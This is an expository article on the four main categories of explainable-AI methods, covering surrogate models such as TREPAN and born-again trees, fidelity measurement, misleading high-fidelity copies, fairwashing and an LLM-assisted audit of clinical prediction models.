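# The four main categories of explainable-AI methods and where each is weakest

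## What explanation methods explain, and how they are sorted into four categories

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, dates the field to the 1980s and describes a recent revival, with several hundred new publications a year. According to *AIリスク対策技術* (2026), the Japan Science and Technology Agency's overview of technology against AI risks, the name spread with a research programme that DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021.

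Some explanation methods describe a whole model, while others explain a single output. Most work on a finished model, but some replace it. One common scheme sorts the methods into four categories: approximating a whole model with a readable one, explaining one decision, building a model that is readable from the start, and highlighting the parts of an input that a deep network used.

### Trained models and black boxes

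A trained model is a function that takes in features, which are items of information such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel, and returns an output such as a number or a label. JST uses a fault alarm to show how machine learning differs from conventional programming. In conventional programming, an engineer writes the rule for detecting a fault, such as a temperature sensor reading above 90°C. In machine learning, the engineer supplies examples of normal and faulty operation, and a training procedure statistically derives a rule for telling them apart. Because nobody wrote that rule, anyone who wants to know it has to work it out.

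Take a bank that scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no features: steady income (A), low debt (B) and long job tenure (C), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its model computes

score = 0.2 + 0.5·A·B + 0.2·C

and the bank approves the loan if the score is 0.6 or more. The product A·B equals 1 only when A and B are both 1, so steady income earns an applicant nothing without low debt, and low debt earns nothing without steady income. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant.

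| Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Long tenure (C) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |

Approval requires both A and B. Job tenure (C) adds 0.2 to anyone's score but never changes a decision, because the highest score without both A and B is 0.4, the lowest score with both is 0.7, and the approval threshold is 0.6. Two complete explanations of this model could therefore disagree about whether tenure matters and both be right, if one explains the score and the other explains the decision.

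People can understand a table of eight rows without help. But thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion kinds of applicant, and at that size the form of the function matters a great deal.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights are the whole model, so a reader can see from them how much each feature counts. The bank's score is not linear, because steady income adds 0.5 for applicants with low debt and 0 for the rest, so no single weight for it is right for everybody.

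A decision tree is a sequence of questions about features, where each answer leads to another question or a verdict. The bank's decisions need only two questions. The first is whether income is steady, and if it isn't, the bank refuses. If it is, the second question is whether debt is low, and the bank approves if so and refuses otherwise. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) list trees, rules and linear models as the small set of model types that researchers recognise as readable. They also note that a tree converts directly into if-then rules, one for each path from the first question to a verdict.

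Neural networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function to it and passes the result on. A deep network has many such layers. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them over many rounds of examples until the outputs are close to the right answers.

The adjustment relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which a result changes when one quantity changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights. To explain a model, researchers more often use the gradient of the output with respect to the input features, since a steep slope suggests that a feature matters. If the bank's features could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient of the score would be 0.5·B for A, 0.5·A for B and 0.2 for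 C. For an applicant with all three advantages, the slopes would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

Anyone with a network's weights can recompute any of its outputs, but doing so rarely helps explain them. IEEE's *Explainable AI* attributes this difficulty to the decision logic being scattered across millions or billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, such as weights), with no readable link between a parameter and a concept. A model is called a black box when people cannot follow its path from input to output.

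Secrecy can also make a model of any size a black box. Guidotti and colleagues describe ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that someone will commit another crime. Among people who did not reoffend, black people were twice as likely as white people to be rated high-risk. The same survey cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points across the three big US credit bureaus. Borrowers cannot tell whether the bureaus' systems have different undisclosed biases or the scores are highly arbitrary.

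Automated discrimination can also occur without a black box. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which screened applicants in the 1970s and 1980s with a computer program that had no information on ethnicity. The program still discriminated against ethnic minorities and women, through surnames and places of birth. An explanation can help people notice a bad rule, but only if they examine it.

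### The four categories by input and output

In whole-model approximation, which some authors call total approximation or a global surrogate, a researcher runs inputs through a black box, records the outputs and trains a second, readable model to reproduce them. The result is the second model and a measure of how often or how closely it agrees with the black box, which Guidotti and colleagues call fidelity and distinguish from accuracy. For a bank, accuracy compares the model's approvals with the record of who repaid, while fidelity compares the copy's approvals with the original's, so a copy can have perfect fidelity to a model that is often wrong.

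The second category, single-decision explanation (or partial rationale), needs the black box and one particular case. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has steady income and long tenure but high debt, with a score of 0.4. An explanation might give each feature's share in that score, as the widely used tools LIME and SHAP do. It might instead give a rule that covers the case, such as "without low debt, no loan", or the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome, which here is lower debt, raising the score to 0.9. It might also identify the past cases in the training data that most influenced the result. All of these explain the decision for one applicant and are not guaranteed to hold for another.

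A readable-by-design model needs no separate explanation because its own workings serve as one. *Techniques for Interpretable ML*, an overview of the field, describes two ways to get a model that is readable as a whole. One is to train it directly under constraints, such as using few features or requiring that its output only rise (or only fall) as a given feature increases. The other is to extract it from an opaque model.

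The first and third categories are closer than their names suggest. Both can produce a small decision tree, and the two trees can look identical. Suppose a bank trains a tree on repayment records and uses it to make decisions. The tree is then the model, and reading it tells the applicant exactly how the bank decides. But if the bank trains the tree on the outputs of a black box and keeps using the black box, the tree only describes the black box and may describe it incorrectly.

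Highlight maps, or saliency maps, require a deep network and one input, usually a picture or a text. The output is a number for each pixel or word, which software displays as colour over the input. Many methods compute these numbers from the network's gradients or other internal quantities. In DARPA's programme, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on self-driving cars and combined these maps with short generated sentences, for example that the car speeds up because the light has turned green.

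### Two distinctions, and a third that causes an overlap

Most of this sorting comes from two distinctions, which *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) sets out in the usual way. A method is either explainable by design or post-hoc, meaning that people apply it to a trained model without changing that model. It is also either global, explaining the model's overall logic, or local, explaining one output. Sources use different terms. *XAI-P-T* (2020), a brief review, calls the global and local post-hoc kinds "model explanation" and "outcome explanation", and IEEE reserves "interpretability" for the stronger property of being able to inspect a model's mechanism directly.

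Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells, and *XAI-P-T* sorts methods into exactly those. They do not coincide with the four categories:

| | Whole model | Single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | whole-model approximation | single-decision explanation, highlight map |
| By design | readable-by-design model | one case traced through a readable model |

The bottom right cell has no category of its own. Speith's example for it is a decision tree too large for anyone to understand as a whole, although a person can still follow any one classification from the first question to the verdict. The top right cell holds two categories. A highlight map explains why a network gave one output for one input, so it is a single-decision explanation. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) classifies it the same way, stating that local explanations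 often rely on either saliency methods or a simple approximation of the model around one case.

The type of model separates the fourth category from the second. This third distinction is between model-agnostic methods, which work on any black box, and model-specific methods, which work on only one kind of model. Gradient-based maps are model-specific because they need a model that has gradients. LIME and one general form of SHAP are model-agnostic because they need only the model's outputs.

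Some methods are hard to place in a single category. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* counts perturbation-based techniques among the saliency methods. With these techniques, a researcher alters the input, for example by covering one patch of an X-ray at a time, and records how far the output drops. The result looks like any other highlight map, but the procedure doesn't use the network's internals and would work just as well on another kind of model. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review of medical systems, counts SHAP as both local and global because it covers individual predictions and a model's overall behaviour.

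Two practical reasons still favor treating highlight maps separately. A picture has many thousands of pixels that mean little individually, whereas any applicant can understand "low debt". Methods that use a network's internals can also fail in ways that methods using only its outputs cannot.

### How other schemes divide the field

The survey by Guidotti and colleagues is probably the closest to the fourfold scheme. It also sorts the literature into four categories, based on the problem each method addresses. Three match categories already described. Model explanation corresponds to whole-model approximation, outcome explanation to single-decision explanation, and transparent box design to building readable models. Highlight maps have no category of their own and are included under outcome explanation. The fourth problem is model inspection, which aims to show some property of a black box,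 such as its sensitivity to one feature, without building a copy of it.

The partial dependence plot, a common inspection tool, shows a model's average output at each value of one feature. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.3 for those without steady income and 0.55 for those with it. The plot correctly shows that income matters. But 0.55 is below the bar of 0.6, so a reader who saw only this plot might conclude that no one with steady income gets a loan, when half of them are approved. The plot describes the whole model but is not itself a model that could replace the original, so it has no obvious place in the four categories.

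DARPA's programme used three strategies, which Kawamura described in *機械学習の説明可能性への取り組み*, Japanese slides on the explainability of machine learning, while the programme was still running. "Deep explanation" meant changing deep networks to make them more explainable, for instance through attention mechanisms, which weight some parts of an input more heavily than others. "Interpretable models" covered families such as Bayesian models and probabilistic logic, which are generally less expressive and less accurate than deep networks but have a structure that is easier to understand. "Model induction" meant treating any model as a black box and either reproducing its behaviour with a simpler model or having a separate model generate the explanation.

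One contractor in the programme, CRA, took the last route literally. It planned to run millions of simulated examples through a system, infer a model of what the system does and write that model as a probabilistic program. The induction strategy combines categories that the fourfold scheme separates, since the simpler model may cover every input or only those close to a particular one. Deep explanation also spans more than one category, because it includes both highlight maps and networks that engineers have redesigned to be more readable.

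JST's 2026 overview starts from the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability and describes two ways to escape it. Researchers can make an accurate black box easier to interpret, or make a readable model more accurate. As an example of the second, JST names a technique already in practical use that optimises tree-like case distinctions and regression formulas together. For black boxes, JST lists global explanations, which attach a readable model that approximates the original, and local explanations, where it groups LIME, SHAP and attention maps together. An attention map displays the weights of an attention mechanism over the input, so it is effectively a highlight map. Like Guidotti and colleagues, JST sees no need for a fourth category.

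| Category | Guidotti and colleagues | DARPA's programme | JST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model approximation | model explanation | model induction | global explanation |
| Single-decision explanation | outcome explanation | model induction | local explanation |
| Readable-by-design model | transparent box design | interpretable models | making readable models more accurate |
| Highlight map | outcome explanation | deep explanation | local explanation |

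JST's black-box side has one more branch that is not in the table. When people already know which aspects of an input should matter, engineers can impose that knowledge as a constraint during training. This is not post-hoc by the usual definition, because it changes the model, but the result is still a deep network whose computation nobody can follow from input to output.

Other Japanese sources do give deep networks a separate heading. The machine-learning researcher Satoshi Hara sorted methods into nearly the same four categories in lecture slides from 2018. A blog post, *Explainable artificial intelligence(XAI)とは* (2020), has three headings: local explanation, global explanation and deep learning, where the deep learning section covers gradient-based highlighting. The post leaves out models that are readable by design. So does Mitsubishi Electric's *説明可能なAI* (2020), a one-page introduction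 that sorts methods into four types by what the user sees: the important features, the important training data, a readable rewriting of the model, or a sentence in ordinary language. The company illustrates the last type with an imagined system that identifies a bird and adds that it based the identification on the long neck and large beak.

### What a taxonomy leaves out

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or propose taxonomies of explanation methods, and concluded that the field is too broad and complex for any single scheme to be useful for every purpose. Some papers sort methods by how they extract information from a model, which suits people who want to develop new methods. Others sort by the form of the result, which helps someone who has to choose a method for a product and knows what its users can understand. A third group uses independent dimensions, such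 as the two distinctions above, and Speith recommends these papers to readers who want an overview. The remaining papers mix these approaches.

The fourfold scheme mixes criteria. Its first three categories depend on when the explanation is introduced and how much it covers, and the fourth depends on the type of model. Speith criticizes schemes that present their categories as mutually exclusive when one method could belong to several, and says newcomers get confused when different papers put the same method under different headings. Both criticisms apply here. They are strong objections to any claim that the four categories divide the whole field into separate groups. They seem less serious if the purpose is to find out where methods fail, because a method in two categories can be open to the objections against both.

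Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) sort methods only into local and global in *Explainable AI techniques*, an article for the innovation laboratory of the French data-protection authority. They report that there is no scientific consensus on what makes an explanation valid. This may partly explain why classifications differ, since without a consensus each community can reasonably group methods by whatever it cares about.

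Gaps are a bigger problem than overlaps, because a method outside the scheme may not be examined at all. Concept activation vectors are an example of such a method. A researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a random set for comparison, then runs both through a trained network and records the output of one chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of outputs apart. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. The researcher then uses gradients to check, for pictures of zebras, whether moving the layer's output slightly in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" score. If it would for nearly all of them, the score is sensitive to stripes.

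This is a post-hoc method, but it produces neither a readable copy of the network nor a map over pixels, and its finding is about zebra pictures in general rather than one decision. JST treats explanation by concepts as a separate, recent topic and as a response to a known complaint that explanations based on low-level features are hard for non-experts to understand. The approach can only detect concepts that someone has thought to test, such as stripes.

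Other methods train a model to output a reason with each answer. Course slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) describe one such framework, Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED). Each training example has a label and a rationale supplied by a person, and the trained model outputs both. A bank, for example, could have loan officers write "debt too high" or "income unsteady" next to each past refusal. The explanation comes with the decision, as it does with a readable model, but the network may still be as opaque as any other.

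Collecting the rationales is laborious. A more basic drawback, according to the slides, is that the explanations may reflect what people expect to hear (plausibility) rather than how the model reached its prediction (faithfulness). If most of the officers' refusals mention debt, the model can learn to output "debt too high" for applicants it turns down on other grounds, and those applicants have no way to tell that the stated reason is wrong.

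## Approximating a whole model with a readable one

A whole-model approximation is easier to check than the reasons a model states for its own decisions. The approximation is itself a model that takes the same inputs and gives the same kind of output as the black box, so anyone who can run both can count how often they disagree. Stated reasons can't be checked this way, because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare them with.

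### The procedure and its objective

To build the copy, a researcher can run the black box on the original training data, new records or artificial cases. The researcher leaves some of these inputs out of the fitting and uses them to measure fidelity.

As a formula, the aim is to choose the model g, from a family G of readable models, that minimises

E[ℓ(g(x), b(x))] + λ·size(g)

Here b is the black box, ℓ is the penalty for a disagreement on input x, and E is the average over some distribution of inputs. The second term penalises size, such as the number of questions in a tree, and λ sets how heavily. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the design goal in this form. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses the first term to measure quality and defines fidelity as 1 minus that term. If ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, fidelity is the share of inputs on which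 the two models agree. For numerical scores, researchers often report R², the share of the variation in the black box's scores that the copy reproduces.

Suppose an analyst wants a linear copy of the bank's score, 0.2 + 0.5·A·B + 0.2·C, and treats the eight kinds of applicant as equally likely. The only obstacle is the product A·B. Its best linear stand-in, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B, which gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 where the product gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. Half of that, plus the rest of the score, is

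0.075 + 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.2C

| A | B | C | Bank's score | Copy's score | Bank's decision | Copy's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.075 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.275 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.325 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.525 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.325 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.525 | refuse | refuse |
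| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.575 | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.775 | approve | approve |

Every score in the copy is off by 0.125, and R² is about 0.73. The copy's decisions match the bank's in seven of eight cases, a fidelity of 87.5%. The exception is the applicant with steady income, low debt and short tenure, whom the bank approves but whose score in the copy leads to a refusal.

A decision tree with one question, about steady income, matches the bank's decision in six of eight cases. Refusing everyone would match just as many, because the bank refuses six of the eight. A tree with two questions, about income and then debt, matches all eight. For this bank, the two-question tree is the smaller and more faithful copy of the decisions, although it omits the score's information about tenure.

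### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying a network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an early general method that gets around a weakness of ordinary tree learning. Each question in a tree divides the examples among its branches, so the questions near the bottom are chosen using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this by using the trained network to label as many new cases as needed.

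TREPAN uses the network in this way at each point where the tree might grow. It collects the training examples that reach that point and adds artificial cases that fit all the answers already given on the path. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. The network then classifies the artificial cases. In the experiments, the algorithm used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

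The tree grows first where growth promises the most fidelity. TREPAN ranks each unfinished branch by

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and already matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and matches on only half scores 0.05, so it goes first.

The questions can have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". To find one, the algorithm picks the best single condition and then tries adding others, with or without raising m. On the bank's decisions, it could start from "steady income", add "low debt" and raise m to 2, which gives "at least 2 of {steady income, low debt}". This question separates approvals from refusals exactly. A branch stops growing when, with high probability, nearly all the inputs that reach it belong to one class. The user can also cap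 the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 questions.

They tested the method on four data sets: heart disease (303 patients); votes in the US Congress (435 members); promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468 examples); and protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000 examples). For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

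| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN's tree | Questions in C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

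The sizes are averages over repeated runs, and they slightly understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees because one "m of n" question can list several conditions. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. So a tree that imitates a good network can predict better than a tree trained on the original data.

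Oddly, in the promoter result the tree matched the truth (87.6%) slightly more often than it matched the network (85.7%). Although it was a respectable classifier, it did a mediocre job of describing the network, which was its purpose.

TREPAN doesn't guarantee how faithful its tree will be on new inputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, an algorithm that does. Its guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the error rate stays below a stated limit with a stated high probability. TREPAC uses PAC theory to estimate how many examples and questions the tree needs, and the paper applies it to a study of gender bias in BERT-family language models. The guarantee covers only the average error over the distribution that supplied the examples, so the tree can still be wrong on every input in a rare group.

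### Born-again trees: from imitation to exact reproduction

Much of the later work is about tree ensembles, such as random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees by averaging or voting. An ensemble is hard to read even though each tree may be easy to read, because an input lands in one leaf of every tree, and the overlaps between those leaves divide the input space into small regions, each with its own output. In *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, Hara and Hayashi (2016) show an example in which just five trees produce around 1,000 regions.

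Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996 to replace the ensemble with one "born-again" tree. Their method resembles TREPAN. The ensemble labels additional samples, which the algorithm uses to find the best question at each point in the tree. The resulting tree imitates the ensemble but doesn't match it everywhere. According to Hara and Hayashi, it also tends to be deep, with complicated rules that people may struggle to interpret.

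*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) finds the smallest single tree that behaves exactly like the ensemble on every possible input, instead of approximating it. Fidelity is therefore 100% and doesn't depend on the choice of sample. The method uses dynamic programming, which solves small pieces of a problem and combines the answers.

*Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) describes the drawbacks of requiring an exact match. Finding the smallest faithful tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, and the computing time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features. The best tree can be as deep as all the ensemble's trees combined, so ten trees of depth three could lead to thirty questions on a single path. Vidal and Schiffer also offer a faster method whose tree is always faithful but may not be the smallest.

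Many branches of a born-again tree also cover regions that contribute nothing to classifying actual samples, because the tree must match the ensemble on every possible input. If the ensemble gives an arbitrary output for an 18-year-old applicant with forty years of job tenure, the tree has to reproduce it.

Recent work keeps the guarantee but relaxes either the form of the copy or the range of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that removes trees from an ensemble and reweights the rest without changing any prediction. The method finds a small ensemble that matches the original on a limited list of inputs, then searches for an input on which the two differ. It adds that input to the list and repeats the process until no such input exists, at which point the two ensembles make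 the same prediction on every input.

Yajima and Matsui (2026) require the compressed model to agree with the original ensemble only where realistic data lie, and Akkerman and colleagues (2026) require it only where the original ensemble is also confident. Both restrictions allow more compression. But a guarantee limited to confident cases seems unsuited to explaining borderline decisions, which are often the ones people dispute. These methods have largely solved the problem of fidelity for tree ensembles of moderate size, but they have done less for readability because the compressed model is still an ensemble.

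### defragTrees: merging regions into a few rules

Hara and Hayashi's defragTrees instead gives up exact agreement with the ensemble in return for a handful of rules. It first lists every yes-or-no question in the ensemble, so that each small region corresponds to one string of answers. In the loan example, with the questions "steady income?", "low debt?" and "long tenure?", the two kinds of approved applicant are the strings (1,1,0) and (1,1,1).

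The method replaces each 0 or 1 with a probability, so one entry can stand for "sometimes yes, sometimes no". The two approved regions can then merge into (1,1,\*), where the star means tenure may take either value. A question with a star drops out of the rule, leaving "approve if income is steady and debt is low". A statistical procedure fits the probabilities and removes regions that hardly any data support, so nobody has to fix the number of rules beforehand. The experiments began with ten regions and repeated the fit from 20 random starting points.

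The ensembles were random forests of 100 trees, trained on two artificial data sets and four others, including spam e-mail and simulated particle physics. defragTrees produced between three and ten rules. Two competing methods, inTrees and Node Harvest, tended to produce 30 to 100, and Breiman and Shang's born-again trees sometimes had more than 100. But the born-again trees and inTrees tended to make the fewest prediction errors.

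The most readable result comes from a data set on the heating needs of 768 simulated buildings:

| Overall height | Wall area | Predicted heating load |
|---|---|---|
| under 5.25 | under 306.25 | 12.33 |
| under 5.25 | 318.50 or more | 14.39 |
| 5.25 or more | under 330.75 | 28.17 |
| 5.25 or more | 343.00 or more | 37.38 |

Breiman and Shang's method needed 66 rules for the same task. Hara and Hayashi infer from the four rules that the forest learned something intuitive, since large buildings need more heat. The rules don't quite cover every building. A low one with a wall area of 310 falls between the first two. On other data sets the rules overlap, and an average test case in the particle-physics set MiniBooNE satisfies 2.5 of them.

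A more serious problem is how Hara and Hayashi judge whether the rules explain the ensemble. They report how often the rules predict the data correctly and treat small errors as evidence that the explanation is adequate. But two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different cases. Checking whether the rules describe the ensemble requires comparing their predictions with the ensemble's.

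### What a single fidelity figure hides

The linear copy agrees with the bank 87.5% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on applicants the bank approves. An average over all cases mostly reflects the common, easy ones, here the refusals, whereas people usually want explanations for the unusual ones. Any fidelity figure also needs to be compared with the score of a trivial copy that always gives the most common answer, which is 75% for this bank.

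It helps to report fidelity separately for each part of the readable model. *ReasonX* (2026) does this for each leaf of an approximating tree, estimating the probability that the black box gives the same answer as the leaf for inputs that end there. In the one-question tree on income, the leaf for unsteady income has a fidelity of 100% and the leaf for steady income only 50%, so a reader can see which half of the tree to trust. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging the regions where a global copy is unreliable, because such a copy may smooth away differences between parts of the data.

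The choice of inputs matters just as much. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs, which need not be the one used to fit the copy. The linear copy in the bank example is wrong only for applicants with steady income, low debt and short tenure, so its fidelity is 100% minus their share of the applicants. It is 98% faithful at a bank where they make up 2% of applicants, but 60% faithful at a bank for young professionals where they make up 40%.

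There is no obviously right way to choose the inputs. TREPAN draws each feature's value independently, subject only to the conditions on the path, so it can generate combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man, and use queries to match the model on them. Using only past records avoids this, but then we know nothing about how the copy behaves when the applicants change.

A more faithful copy is usually larger, and at some point it becomes too large to read. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) in which people found longer explanations harder to simulate accurately. There is no agreed size at which a model stops being readable. Two questions are easy to follow, but thirty on one path, or several hundred rules, would be too many for most readers, even though each rule is simple.

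### Equal outputs, different reasons

Even a readable model with perfect fidelity can misrepresent how the original model decides. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have both steady income and low debt and rejects everyone else, and that every actual applicant has either both or neither. Then "approve if income is steady" and "approve if debt is low" both reproduce all of the model's decisions, so the recorded outputs can't distinguish them, and neither rule shows that the model requires both conditions.

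Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with an equally small example. A black box uses only a feature that people consider illegitimate, but a legitimate feature always has the same value, so a copy that uses only the legitimate feature has perfect fidelity. They also show that a misleading copy with high fidelity exists whenever a readable model can roughly reconstruct the illegitimate feature from the legitimate ones, as it might reconstruct race from postcodes.

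They then tested whether such copies fool people, using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. First, 47 law students marked which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students were clearest about forbidding race and gender, and they considered previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court the most relevant. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not the other two, along with three copies of it that used different mixtures of the four features. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one copy, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

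| Rules shown | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Copy with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Copy with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Copy with jail and failure to appear, without race and gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Warning the students that the explanations were correlational, not causal, doesn't seem to have helped much. Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between roughly one in ten and seven or more in ten is too large to be chance. The model was also built to be objectionable, so the study shows that high-fidelity copies can mislead, but not how often copies made in good faith do.

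In a follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations interactively, for instance by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. One of the six trusted the model.

The same problem can arise without any intent to deceive when engineers approximate slow simulations with fast models and then apply explanation methods to the fast model. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, warn that several approximations can be equally accurate yet rely on completely different internal logic, so a design decision may rest on an artefact of whichever one the engineer picked. They propose fitting several kinds of approximation and checking whether the explanations agree, and they try this on simulations of a hybrid-electric aircraft and urban segregation. The check is better at exposing unreliable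 explanations than at confirming reliable ones, because all the approximations learn from the same sample and can share its gaps.

### Fairwashing

If many copies are about equally faithful, whoever supplies the explanation can choose the most flattering. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values, and they automated the process. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

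(1 − β)·disagreement + β·unfairness + λ·(number of rules)

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A higher β favours copies that look fair over more accurate ones. In the imagined setting, a company faces a group of people who complain of discrimination and demand one explanation that covers them all.

The black boxes were random forests. One used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other used the Florida records that ProPublica had collected to predict reoffending. For each data set, the team generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the black box and picked the most faithful of those.

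| | Unfairness of black box | Unfairness of chosen copy | Fidelity of chosen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (white and black people) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An automated auditing tool that ranks features by influence also gave misleading results for the copies. It ranked gender second in the income model but last in its copy, and race fifth in the reoffending model but thirteenth in its copy.

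The income copy, with 90.8% fidelity, is more worrying than the reoffending copy. The reoffending copy disagrees with the original model on one decision in four, which should not satisfy any auditor who asks for its fidelity. Low unfairness is also easy to achieve if fidelity doesn't matter. A copy that refuses every loan treats all groups identically, and it still agrees with 75% of the example bank's decisions.

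The copy's fidelity to the black box limits this kind of fairwashing. Within one group, the copy's rate of favourable predictions can differ from the black box's rate by no more than the share of that group on which the two disagree. The unfairness figure can therefore shift by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. For the income copy to lower the figure from 0.13 to 0.058, those rates must add up to at least 7.2 percentage points. If an auditor required 99% fidelity in each group, a copy could hide at most two percentage points of unfairness.

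This limit applies only to differences in outcomes, and only if the auditor checks each group, because a high overall figure can hide a poor one for a small minority. It does not constrain the bail copies, which matched the model's predictions about 98% of the time but misrepresented which features it used.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed testing for fairwashing by comparing a copy's fidelity across subgroups. A large gap is suspicious, but any imperfect copy will have some gap, and the paper concludes that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated in general. Aïvodji and colleagues found another possible sign in their own copies, which were slightly less faithful for people outside the complaining group because the search had tailored the copies to that group.

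### Approximations as tools for debugging and audit

Most of these objections apply to copies presented as the final account of a model. Approximation is easier to defend when the reader can still query the original and the copy comes with a record of its errors. A developer who sees a strange rule in the copy can then test it against the original.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested this use. They trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial to predict a patient's risk of death, or of either death or dependency, within six months. They then made 24 altered versions, each with one planted flaw: a subgroup whose risk the model understated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an implausible jump at some value of a measurement. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each of the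 32 models three times. It could see only the predictions for inputs it chose, and it had to write a formula approximating the model and list any problems.

The formulas reproduced the models' scores with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for the kind of formula an analyst would fit. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst-style formulas. A 128-term formula is faithful and a program can use it, but hardly anyone would call it readable. Neural networks were the hardest to approximate, with an average R² of 0.941.

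The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. An ordinary script found all 24 planted flaws, though Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to expect. The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something present in the model but too small to count, and 15% of all checkable reports described something not found in the model.

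A faithful description of a model can still be wrong about the world. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, such as one factor changing the effect of another. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for pairs of features drawn at random. The models had learned a good deal of noise, which a faithful description reproduces.

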